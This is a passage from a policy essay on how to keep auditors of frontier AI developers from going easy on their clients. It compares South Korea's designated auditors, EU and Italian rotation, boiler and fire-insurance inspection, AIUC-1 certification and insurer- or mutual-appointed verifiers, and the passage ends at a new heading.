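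Neither institute resembles an eligibility auditor yet. In these and similar exercises, evaluators have mostly worked through the developer API, though they have also received some unpublished documents and versions of models that do not refuse requests. Early access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. This access may be enough to find a dangerous ability, but evaluators learn little from it about how the company makes decisions or protects its models from theft.

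Participation in CAISI's federal testing is also voluntary, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A state evaluator doesn't depend on developers' fees but still needs their cooperation to see their next models. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors may avoid awkward findings for this reason. Public funding alone therefore doesn't bring q to zero. The evaluator also needs a legal right of access, or a backstop that refuses cover to developers that withhold access.

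The SAFE AI Act would go much further. According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), proposes civil penalties but doesn't specify who would pay for the evaluators.

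Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not start until July 2028, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar plan, modelled on the federal examiners who work inside large banks and nuclear plants. Government agencies would first define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, and publish them within six months. Examiners would then check whether a company's safeguards match the level of its models. Publishing the standard first is sensible because it leaves examiners less room to be lenient and gives developers better grounds for appeal if an examiner is unfair.

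Resident examiners could also catch a developer that switches on its full safeguards only when an auditor visits. But they would work every day with the people they are checking, and might come to see things the same way. Moving them between companies would help, but they would lose some of the knowledge that makes residence worthwhile.

Stein and colleagues compared nine American auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to be more involved where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be badly hurt. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most critical tests, especially those that look inside the model. Under public supervision, private firms could review governance and security and run tests that need only the model's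 answers.

The comparison shows who audits those industries but doesn't measure how well they do it, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. It also suggests that a state evaluator for AI would be affordable. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, and 300 people at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $90 million a year. They recommend funding this with a mix of public money and industry fees.

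### Political control, effort and secrets

A government that controls the auditors can use them against companies it dislikes or go easy on its favourites. Tech Policy Press, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that a federal review staffed by the intelligence community and influenced by the technology giants would be no better than relying on company executives' judgment. Setting the levy by formula and choosing auditors by random draw would remove two of politicians' most useful means of control. A narrow mandate, like the one in the *Framework*, would also limit their control by keeping examiners out of content moderation and business decisions.

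Some political influence is unavoidable, because the government would still decide which audits count for access to its money. Moving the fund to a nonprofit would reduce that influence but leave more room for influence by the industry. For a backstop, political influence is probably the better risk to accept, since taxpayers would bear much of the loss if an auditor wrongly passed a developer.

Another objection is that an auditor with a fixed fee and guaranteed work has no reason to do the work well. Suppose an auditor paid $5 million can do a superficial audit for $3 million and keep the other $2 million (C in the earlier condition). If back-checks give a 20% chance of discovery, a penalty above $10 million makes cheating unprofitable. Three firms sharing the twelve audits equally would each earn $20 million a year, so a suspension from the pool of just over six months would cost a firm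 more than $10 million in fees. If the back-checks missed half of the superficial audits they examined, the chance of discovery would fall to 10% and the suspension would have to last more than a year.

Somebody must have the power to impose that suspension. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. The fund could also give more work to firms whose findings survive back-checks, though with so few audits a year it would have to be careful not to reward luck. Developers could still buy advice from a particular expert, as long as that expert doesn't also audit them.

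Developers' strongest objection concerns confidentiality, because an assigned auditor might examine one company's unreleased model and then its main rival's a month later. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and testing laboratories. They do, but a company usually chooses those firms and can drop one it no longer trusts.

A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure computing environments and methods for analysing encrypted data. These precautions protect documents and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better than they protect ideas, because an auditor who has learned that a rival's new training method works can't forget it.

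Letting each developer reject one auditor from the pool would bring back much of the original problem, because with only three auditors, each would know that it could lose a client by writing a harsh report. Developers should instead have to convince someone outside the companies and the audit firms that an auditor has a specific conflict, such as recent work for a competitor. An auditor could also agree not to work for any AI developer for a year or two after seeing its rivals' secrets, but the fund would have to pay enough to make that worthwhile.

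## South Korea and the European Union: designated company auditors and mandatory rotation

A government can take the choice of auditor away from a company without setting up a common fund. In South Korea, a regulator picks a listed company's auditor for three years in every nine, and the company pays for the audit. The European Union lets companies choose their auditors but makes them change after a fixed period. Both rules apply to financial audits, in which an accounting firm checks a company's published accounts. They cover thousands of companies, so researchers have far more data than a handful of AI developers will provide.

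### Familiarity and inexperience

An auditor that has kept a client for years usually expects to keep it for several more, and those future fees are a reason not to offend the client. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, traces this argument to a 1981 paper by Linda DeAngelo. Under a time limit, the fees at stake shrink as the end approaches, and the auditor knows that a competitor will soon examine the same books. The US audit regulator's 2011 consultation paper on rotation included one speaker's view that Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron, would have treated Enron very differently in 1996 had it known that another firm was taking over in 1997. In the incentive condition, q × V > p × L, rotation lowers V and the successor raises p.

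The case against rotation is that a new auditor doesn't know where to look. One American study that Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta review found fraudulent accounts more likely in an auditor's first three years. Another found that new auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that were heading for bankruptcy. But the companies in those studies chose when to change auditors, and a company with something to hide may be more likely to change, so the new auditor could be a result of the trouble rather than a cause. Countries that require rotation provide better evidence.

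Theorists also disagree about mandatory rotation. Gietzmann and Sen concluded in 2002 that it is worth its cost only where an auditor depends heavily on a few clients. AI verification fits this condition well, but rotation also requires several qualified auditors.

### Six years of choice, then three of designation

South Korea changed its external audit law after a fraud of 5.7 trillion won (about $5 billion) at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. The company's auditor, Anjin, had missed the fraud, according to Asia Economy's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* (2022). The National Assembly passed the revision in September 2017, and it took effect in November 2018. The Financial Services Commission's *Revision to the Act on External Audit of Stock Companies* (2017) compares the revision to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed after Enron.

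In South Korea, a listed company chooses its own auditor for six financial years. The regulator then designates a different firm for the next three, after which the company chooses again. The rule also covers large unlisted companies whose owners run them. A company is exempt if an official review of its accounts in the previous six years found nothing wrong. The first designated audits under this cycle covered the 2020 financial year.

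The regulator can also designate an auditor at any time for one of 27 reasons, such as three consecutive years of losses or a missed deadline for hiring an auditor. South Korea had used selective designation for years before the new law extended it.

The same law also moved the choice of auditor from managers to audit committees and introduced standards for how many hours an audit should take. An auditor that lets a fraud through can now be fined up to five times its fee. The fine alone would be a weak deterrent. If an honest report carries a 50% chance of losing five future fees, even the maximum fine outweighs that expected loss only if the auditor thinks discovery is more likely than not. A designated auditor can't lose the audit by being honest, so even a small chance of a fine may be enough to deter it.

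### Matching firms to companies

The regulator sorts accounting firms into tiers, mainly by size, and assigns the largest companies to the top tier. In 2020 a firm needed 600 accountants for the top tier and 120 for the second. In the first round, Deloitte Anjin took over the audit of Samsung Electronics from Samil PwC, which had audited the company for many years (Jun, 2019). Deloitte Anjin was assigned the country's most prominent company even though it had missed the Daewoo fraud.

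Son Byung-du, then vice chairman of the Financial Services Commission, acknowledged in June 2020 that the method gave little weight to the quality of an audit firm's work, according to Asia Economy's *Measures to Improve Audit Quality to Be Prepared by the End of This Year* (2020). He said critics accused auditors of enjoying the higher fees while neglecting quality.

In late 2022 the regulator limited designated audits of companies with assets above 2 trillion won to the four largest audit firms (Ji, *Starting Next Month, Auditor Appointment Method Changes*). One of the four will often be the outgoing auditor, and another may be disqualified by advisory work it sells to the company. The regulator may then have only two firms to choose from.

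### Paying an auditor that someone else picked

The company negotiates the fee with the firm that the regulator has designated. Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports how fees and hours changed, using a study by the Korean Accounting Association. The 2019 column gives the companies' figures from just before designation.

| Companies in the six-plus-three cycle | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
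|---|---|---|---|
| Average audit fee (million won) | 136 | 197 | 230 |
| Average audit hours | 1,696 | 2,025 | 2,193 |
| Companies with a designated auditor | none yet | 220 | 593 |

Fees rose by 45% in the first year and hours by 19%, so longer audits account for a little under half of the increase in fees and higher hourly rates for the rest. Hourly rates stayed about the same at companies that still chose their auditors, so general inflation can't explain the higher rates. The figures for 2021 are harder to interpret because many more companies had joined by then.

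Companies complained of high fees and unreasonable demands for documents. A company that can't refuse its auditor has little power to bargain. In 2022 the regulator responded by taking points off audit firms that abused their position. In Gujarat, the researchers had avoided bargaining over fees by fixing the fee in advance.

In South Korea, companies kept paying their auditors but lost the power to dismiss them, and the auditors charged more and became more demanding. This is some evidence that who selects an auditor affects its leniency more than who pays it, though many people worry about who pays. If a public reinsurance scheme for AI assigns auditors and bills the developers, it should at least set the hourly rate, or developers will have a fair complaint about the price.

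### Did the audits get better?

In Gujarat, a second team could check an audit by measuring the same chimney, but nobody re-audits thousands of companies, so researchers look for indirect signs of audit quality in the accounts. They usually use discretionary accruals. An accrual is income or a cost that a company records before cash changes hands, such as a sale in December that the customer will pay for in March. Some accruals depend on managers' estimates, and if these are larger than the company's business seems to justify, managers may be inflating profits.

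The Accounting Association found that the main improvement came before the designated auditors arrived. Among companies due for designation in 2020, average discretionary accruals fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019. Auditors also made more corrections in 2019. Companies took this as proof that the prospect of any new auditor is enough and that the regulator needn't choose the auditor. They may be partly right, but the new law's tougher penalties, which took effect only two months before 2019 began, could also have caused the improvement.

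If the prospect of a successor does make auditors careful, South Korea's timetable loses some of the benefit, because everyone knows years ahead when the regulator will assign an auditor. A scheme could instead give each AI developer a one-in-three chance of being assigned an auditor each year. On average, it would assign as many audits as South Korea's timetable, but a lenient auditor could be replaced in any year. But an auditor assigned for one year would have to learn about a complicated company from scratch and would then leave.

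Two studies in the September 2025 issue of the same Korean journal reach opposite conclusions about audit quality in the designated years. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025) compares changes in audit quality at designated companies with changes at other companies, and finds that designation improved quality. The gains were largest where auditors put in more effort. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) follows listed companies from 2017 to 2022 and finds that quality fell on average but rose at companies that had kept their previous auditor for six years or more.

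The second study suggests an explanation. The rule counts the years in which a company chose its auditor freely, not the years it spent with one firm. A company that hired a new auditor in 2017 could have to replace it for 2020, just as the auditor was getting to know the business. Such a company bears the full cost of changing auditors even though it had no long relationship to break up. An average over all designated companies mixes these cases with the ones the law was meant for, so whether it is positive or negative can depend on the sample and the comparison group.

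Other results are also mixed. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found better reporting under designation, based on whether companies smoothed their profits from year to year. Mun (2023) found no significant effect on accruals in a small sample from the first years of designation. The regulator doesn't publish which companies it has designated, so Mun had to infer this from the rules. Misclassified companies would make a real effect look smaller.

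Studies of the older, selective form of designation disagree in a similar way. A 2009 study by Kim and Yi found less manipulation of earnings after the regulator imposed a new auditor, but *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) found no improvement. The regulator picked companies it already suspected, so comparable companies that it left alone are hard to find.

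Yoon and Chung (2025), in *Regulatory reinforcement, audit effort, and market perceptions of restatements*, used a different measure, restatements, which are companies' corrections of accounts they have already published. Their estimates, from 12,970 yearly observations of listed companies from 2016 to 2022, imply that the 2018 reform was associated with about 37% more audit hours and 68% higher fees. Restatements became more frequent and more serious, and the extra hours accounted statistically for 44% of that increase.

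The link between more restatements and longer audits suggests that auditors were finding old mistakes, rather than that companies were making more. Investors seem to have agreed, because after the reform a restatement no longer made them give less weight to a company's reported profits. The study compares the years before and after the reform without a control group, so it can't separate the effect of designation from that of the penalties, the standards on hours or other changes over the period. Still, restatements come closest here to a back-check that finds accounts an auditor wrongly passed. An AI scheme could collect similar evidence by asking each new auditor to list what its predecessor had missed.

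### When the company chooses again

The first designated companies went back to choosing their own auditors in 2023. Their audit fees then fell significantly, according to *Does excellence in corporate governance restrain audit fee discounts*. The first of the two 2025 journal studies found that audit quality fell as well. Audit firms bidding for a client may have promised less work or become more eager to please. But quality was no worse at these companies than at companies that had changed auditors for other reasons, so part of the decline may come from having a new auditor.

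Companies wanted to choose their own auditors for nine years instead of six before designation, and the Accounting Association said that this would probably do little harm. The government shelved the idea in 2023, preferring to wait until one full cycle had passed (Asia Economy, *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged*). Since 2025, however, a company with excellent audit governance can put off designation for three years. It needs 800 points out of 1,000, and the regulator expected 35 to 40 companies to qualify (Asia Economy, *'Periodic Designation System' Grace Period Criteria Revealed*). The independence of the audit function counts for 300 points, and outside awards can add 50 extra.

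A similar exception would be risky for AI. Developers would compete to look well governed on paper, and those that succeeded would be exempt from the audit most likely to reveal whether their documents were accurate.

In July 2026 the Commission proposed giving quality more weight in the matching. Sung (2026) reports on the news site iNews24 that a second-tier firm could audit companies with assets of 2 to 5 trillion won if its quality score was at least 95% of the top tier's average, or in the top fifth of its own tier. Asia Economy's *Mid-Sized Accounting Firms with High Audit Quality* (2026) adds that such a firm would need one and a half times the standard capacity to pay damages. The largest firms would have to set up committees with a majority of outsiders to oversee audit quality.

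By autumn the regulator's main worry was cheap audits. In October it said it would examine companies whose audit hours had dropped sharply. Park (2026), in the online newspaper Newsway, attributes the pressure on fees to competition between firms and to clients who want a discount because auditors now use AI. In June, Choi Woon-yeol, the head of the accountants' institute, had suggested that firms that underbid might lose designated work (Metro Seoul, 2026). At the end of November the business newspaper Edaily (2026) reported that the authorities would review the whole designation system from scratch, starting in 2027. They face research that finds much higher fees without a clear improvement in quality, and a fear that firms will undercut each other again wherever designation ends.

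Choi's idea would suit an AI scheme in which verifiers do both assigned and developer-paid work. A verifier that offered developers a suspiciously cheap audit would lose its share of assigned audits, and it couldn't regain that share by pleasing a developer.

### Europe adopts rotation and America drops it

The European Commission proposed mandatory rotation in 2011. The final rule, Regulation 537/2014, covers listed companies, banks and insurers. A company chooses and pays its own auditor, and can keep the same firm for up to ten years. Its national government may extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. After that, the outgoing firm cannot audit the company again for four years.

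Such long limits do little to change an auditor's incentives for most of the term. In the earlier example, with an annual fee of $5 million, leniency was profitable until only two fees remained. A ten-year or 20-year limit would therefore make honesty the better choice only in the last two years.

In the United States, a government study found no clear evidence that rotation would help. The audit regulator nevertheless asked for comments in 2011 on whether to require it, perhaps only for auditors that had served more than ten years, and held public hearings in 2012. Companies and accounting firms objected strongly. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid the rule, and the regulator soon dropped the idea. Spain had adopted mandatory rotation but repealed it before any company reached the time limit.

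### Two readings of Italy's experience

Italy passed a rotation law in 1975 and has applied it to all listed companies since the mid-1980s. Under the original law, a company appointed an auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. Most companies kept their auditor for the full nine years.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta expected auditors to be strictest in their last three-year term, when they could not be reappointed. They studied 171 companies from 1985 to 2004, all audited by large international firms, and measured how far each company's working capital exceeded the level predicted from its sales. This excess was lower in the last term than in the first by 1.2% of sales. For a company with sales of €500 million, that is €6 million less in accruals that might be inflating its profits. They conclude that auditors became stricter as the end of their tenure approached.

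Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, also found that Italian companies' accounts were worse in an auditor's first three years than later. But they took this as evidence against rotation, because every forced change starts those three years again.

Both papers describe much the same pattern but explain it differently. If inexperience were the whole problem, most of the improvement should come early, as the auditor learns the business, whereas it should come late if the approaching end of the auditor's tenure matters. In the first study's simplest comparison, accruals hardly differed between the first and second terms and dropped in the third, which favors the incentive explanation. Disciplinary records support the inexperience explanation, so both effects are probably real. Of the partners whom the Italian regulator suspended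 between 1992 and 2004, 58% were in their first three years with the client, although only 39% of the first study's observations come from an auditor's first three years.

Neither study can show what Italian audits would have been like without rotation, since every listed company had to rotate auditors. The first study also assumes that cautious accounts are good, although an auditor worried about lawsuits could make them too pessimistic.

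A third study, *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality*, reports that audit quality improved right after a company changed audit firms and that total fees paid to the auditor stayed the same. In Italy, such improvements seem to come from companies audited by smaller firms, which Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta left out of their study.

The 2015 paper also found that new auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year for 16% less money, so they earned about 28% less per hour. They made up for the discount with higher fees later, and outgoing auditors charged 7% more than normal in their final year. The early discount further weakens the case for rotation, because a firm that has lost money on the first audit badly needs to keep the client for the later ones. A fixed fee would prevent this discounting.

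### Changing the partner instead of the firm

An audit firm's partners are the senior accountants who own it. The lead partner runs a client's audit and signs the report. The EU requires the lead partner to change after at most seven years, and the United States after five. Changing the lead partner costs much less than changing the firm, because the files and most of the team stay.

Partner rotation also does less. The firm still expects the same fees, so V hardly changes, and a new partner who loses an important client will have to explain it to colleagues. The new partner will probably use the same methods and so may miss the same things. Partner rotation can break up a personal friendship, which the condition doesn't include but which certainly influences people.

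The evidence on rotating partners is as divided as the evidence on rotating firms. A study of China found that partner rotation helped in regions with weak legal institutions and that changing firms brought no clear benefit. But most of the firm changes happened because the old firm could no longer do the work, so they are a poor test of a regular limit on tenure. Italy has required rotation of both partners and firms since 2006. *Audit quality under a dual mandatory auditor rotation rule* points out that studies of only one kind of rotation can't predict the combined effect of both.

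Requiring verifiers under the FRONTIER Act to change their lead assessors every few years would add little burden, even if there are too few verifiers to rotate firms as well.

### What an outgoing auditor can still sell

Accounting firms also sell tax advice and consulting, and may find these easier to sell to a company once they no longer audit it. The EU bans auditors from selling their clients many kinds of advice and limits the fees for the rest, but most of these restrictions end when the firm stops being the auditor. A firm in its last year as auditor may therefore hope to become the company's consultant.

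With the earlier values of q = 0.5, p = 0.05 and L = $100 million, leniency is more profitable than honesty if the auditor has more than $10 million of future income to protect. Suppose that a firm doing its final audit hopes to sell the client $4 million of advice a year for the next five years. It has no future audit fees to lose, but it could lose $20 million of consulting income, so leniency is still more profitable. Banning the firm from selling advice to the client for two years after the audit would leave $12 million at stake, which is still above the threshold. A three-year ban would leave $8 million, making honesty more profitable.

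The same applies to designated auditors, who can't lose the audit but may want the client's other business. South Korea's 2017 law widened the list of services an auditor may not sell to its client and extended the ban to the client's subsidiaries. From 2026, listed companies must also disclose their contracts with consulting firms in the auditor's network (Samil PwC, *GAAS*, 2026). Disclosure makes these contracts easier to spot but doesn't stop a company from offering them after the audit ends.

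AI verifiers could have even more to sell to developers, including security tests, training data and advice on passing the next audit. They might also hope for a job or an investment from a developer. A scheme that assigns or rotates verifiers would need to ban all such sales, jobs and investments for several years after the last audit.

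## Inspectors appointed by insurers: from steam boilers to AI cover

Assigning and rotating auditors leaves them with less to fear from their clients. Another approach is to have the inspector chosen by someone who loses money when an inspection is wrong. An insurer is the obvious candidate, since it pays for the accidents its inspectors fail to prevent. Insurers have sent out inspectors since the age of steam, and several proposals would have them do the same for AI.

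### A policy that came with an inspector

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The next year, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. They believed that most explosions came from poor materials, neglect and careless operation, and that a trained inspector could find these problems in time.

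A factory owner paid one premium for both inspection and insurance. The insurer's inspector examined the boiler before the insurer would cover it, then returned regularly and told the owner what to repair. The insurer could cancel the policy if the owner refused, and it paid if the boiler exploded despite the inspections. Boiler insurers have generally spent more on inspections than on claims, so their product resembles a maintenance service with a guarantee.

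An owner who dislikes a strict inspector can move to another insurer, so q is not zero in the incentive condition q × V > p × L. But an insurer that passes a dangerous boiler to keep a customer must also pay for the damage if it explodes. If, to use invented figures, a cracked boiler has a 5% chance of exploding in a year and would do $100,000 of damage, insuring it costs $5,000 a year in expected claims, far more than the insurer could earn from a premium of a few hundred dollars. If the boiler does explode, the insurer learns of the mistake from the claim, without anyone having to repeat the inspection.

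Insurers already employed boiler inspectors when states began to require inspections, and most states came to let an insurer's employee carry out the required inspection of a boiler that the insurer covers. The inspector must first pass an examination and obtain a state commission, which the state can withdraw. The inspector reports to the state, which issues the operating certificate. State employees inspect many of the uninsured boilers. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which state officials set up in 1919, gives inspectors a common examination.

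Around 1900, several hundred boilers exploded in the United States each year, killing a few hundred people. By the 1990s, accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed roughly a dozen people a year. The decline was not all due to insurers, because over the same period steel replaced iron, welding replaced riveted seams, and many factories switched from steam engines to electric motors.

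Explosions were still common four decades after the Hartford company opened. In 1905 one at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The boiler had cracked where two plates overlapped, and an ordinary inspection would not have shown the crack. Massachusetts responded with rules on how to build boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code a few years later. This history is therefore better evidence for combining insurers' inspections with a public construction standard than for relying on inspections alone.

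### The laboratory that fire insurers paid for

Fire insurers faced a similar problem with electricity. In 1894 they backed a small testing laboratory, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It wrote standards for electrical equipment and tested products against them. Insurers paid for both the laboratory and the fires that followed its mistakes, and Weil argues that UL earned its authority during that period.

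Manufacturers later took over the cost of UL's testing and still pay it today. No general law requires the UL mark, but Trout and colleagues describe how insurers and retailers came to expect it. Electrical codes, which states and cities adopt as law, now require certain products to be certified by an approved body such as UL.

UL remained useful after manufacturers began to pay. In 1996 it introduced a standard for a circuit breaker that detects dangerous electrical arcs, and the national electrical code required such breakers from 1999. Trout and colleagues cite government engineers' estimate that these breakers could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although other improvements in wiring and appliances probably contributed.

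Weil emphasises buyers' own interest in safety, but insurers also benefit when the mark is accurate, because they pay for the damage from many fires. A public reinsurance scheme could use that interest by having developers pay for audits while insurers, or the state, decide which auditors' reports to accept.

Car insurance is a closer model for harm to outsiders. Nearly every US state requires drivers to insure against injuring other people, and insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians can't choose which cars other people buy, but insurers have a reason to prevent injuries to them because they may have to pay the claims.

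### AIUC-1: a certificate tied to insurance

AIUC, the AI insurance company where Trout works, offers the nearest thing in AI to the Hartford company's policy. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, systems that can do things like issue refunds or change software with little human oversight. An audit firm reviews the vendor's controls every year, and testers probe the agent every quarter. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do.

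AIUC-1's requirements are fairly concrete. To limit invented answers, for instance, it calls for filters that check an answer against its sources and for citations the user can see. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other standards and find that only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on reaching set scores in standardized tests. They disclose that three of them work for AIUC and that the others take no position on the standard's merits.

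AIUC runs the quarterly tests. It is separate from the vendor, but it also sells the insurance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the audit firms and issues the certificate. The vendor chooses the audit firm and presumably pays it. Schellman was the first authorized auditor, and the British certification company BSI also audits vendors' controls.

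The audit firm therefore has the usual reason to please its client. AIUC's founders say they have a reason to be strict, because the company would directly bear losses on certified agents. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, reports that Zack Korman disagrees and sees a conflict of interest at every step of the arrangement.

How strict AIUC has reason to be depends largely on its share of the losses. In new lines of insurance such as AI, as Trout and colleagues explain, specialized agents often write policies on an insurer's behalf. The insurer normally pays the claims, so such an agent has less reason to be strict than the Hartford company had. For example, an agent that keeps 15% of a $200,000 premium would earn $30,000 if the vendor buys the policy and nothing if the agent fails the vendor. The insurer could give the agent more reason to be strict by ending the arrangement after heavy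 losses or paying a higher commission when claims are low.

Another weakness is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit and which tools and data that agent uses, so a certificate may not cover the version a customer runs.

Zeltser also observed that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority. That has begun to change. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AIUC announced a joint assurance certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on whether technology vendors protect their customers' data.

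AIUC-1 would not work as an eligibility audit for frontier developers. It covers businesses that use or sell agents and has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at those suppliers, because one failure could lead to many claims at once. Insurers that follow this advice will have no direct financial reason to inspect the model developers.

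### Putting the insurer in the verifier's place

Weil's alternative to IVOs would require those developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would take over the IVO's job. The insurer could hire the same specialists or pay an independent firm to evaluate the developer. The developer would still cover the cost through its premium, but the evaluator would answer to a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

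Insurers would base premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely a developer deploys its models. They would charge more when the evidence was unclear, which would raise premiums for developers that disclosed little. Policies would last a year, and a major new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers could also require repairs as a condition of continued cover, as boiler insurers did.

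Weil rejects the liability shields in some IVO plans and would keep developers liable for the harm they cause. The government would set minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and Weil thinks neither task would require officials to judge which models are safe. That seems too optimistic for large losses. How much capital an insurer needs depends on how likely it is to pay, so a solvency regulator would have to take some view of the risk.

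Developers could also shop for a lenient insurer. Weil replies that an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. That discourages underpricing when losses are frequent, but an insurer that ignores the risk of a rare disaster will probably still have a profitable decade. The executives who sold the policies may have collected their bonuses and left before anyone learns that the premiums were too low.

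Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in the most extreme catastrophes, because the insurer could not cover the losses. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. But those are the risks a backstop exists to cover, and overseeing them takes the government expertise that Weil doubted when he criticised the licensing of IVOs.

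His better argument for insurers is that large and small risks overlap. Protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring agents should prevent ordinary losses as well as catastrophes. His example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, to which weakened safeguards and failed containment contributed. An insurer that checks for these weaknesses to avoid moderate claims would also make a disaster less likely.

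### Developers insuring one another

Dattani, Trout and Kvist, who proposed the developer-owned mutual in September 2026, all work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in insurance becoming central to AI governance. The kind of institution they propose is old. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they point to America's first fire mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 and which encouraged its members to build in brick.

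Trout (January 2026) gives a fuller account of the idea in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. The article describes a nonprofit mutual that would charge each member according to its risk and level of activity. The mutual could pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because competitors would get much of the benefit. It would also choose the inspectors and pay them from members' premiums.

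Because members share losses, the mutual has a reason to be strict with a careless member, but less reason to restrict a risky practice they all share. If every developer wants to release models after only two weeks of testing, none of them will vote for a two-month rule. Trout's safeguard is that no member would control the board. With only a few large developers, that would require a limit on each one's votes, and probably some outside directors.

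Developers may also prefer not to join the mutual. The largest can set up a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft have them, according to Trout. A captive adds almost no outside check, because its inspectors work for the company they inspect and the parent still bears the loss. US insurance law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but would not allow the mutual to exclude a developer arbitrarily.

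If developers didn't form a mutual, Trout would consider making catastrophe cover compulsory and having insurers provide it through a joint company. Liability rules could have a similar effect with less compulsion. Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make AI companies share the damages that one of them can't pay. This could lead them to insure each other, as many of the largest American law firms already do even though they compete for the same clients.

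The table compares who controls and pays for the inspection in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the inspector | Who pays | Who bears the loss after a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Insurer | Owner, through the premium | Insurer |
| UL in its early years | Fire insurers | Fire insurers | Fire insurers |
| UL today | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Buyers and their insurers |
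| AIUC-1, yearly audit | Vendor | Presumably the vendor | The insurer behind the policy |
| AIUC-1, quarterly tests | AIUC | Presumably the vendor | The insurer behind the policy, and AIUC if it shares the losses |
| Weil's compulsory insurance | Insurer that the developer picks | Developer, through the premium | Insurer, up to the limit of the policy |
| Developers' mutual | Mutual | Members, through their premiums | Members, up to the limit of the cover |

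### What cyber insurers did

Insurers with money at stake don't always inspect. Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity, draw on the history of cyber insurance to argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make companies safer.

For years, cyber insurers relied on long annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature and says it never developed a way to verify the answers. CSIS also credits cyber insurers with largely determining companies' security practices. These claims are compatible because an insurer can require a safeguard without sending anyone to check that it works.

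Some insurers made it harder for customers to learn from cyberattacks. After a breach, they sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This reduced the expected damages but left the customer less able to prevent the next breach. Because a liability insurer pays for lawsuits, hiding the cause of an accident can save it as much money as preventing one.

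Trout, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff, acknowledges these failures but says that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require measures such as a second proof of identity at login. An insurer can look for an unprotected server from the outside, but the most important safeguards at an AI developer are internal, so an AI insurer would need access that a cyber insurer can often do without.

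Trout also observes that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers struggle to judge individual customers. Insurers can use a customer's size and industry to set prices that are adequate overall. Trout finds this encouraging because even a crude premium rises as a company does more of a risky activity. But it also supports the sceptics, since insurers can make money without finding out which customers are careful.

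Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurance needs help from the law. He wants companies to be required to disclose incidents. He would also make developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of negligence, which would leave less to dispute in court. He cites workers' compensation as a precedent. After the states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines also improved over those years, so the figure doesn't isolate the engineers' effect.

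### One insurer or many?

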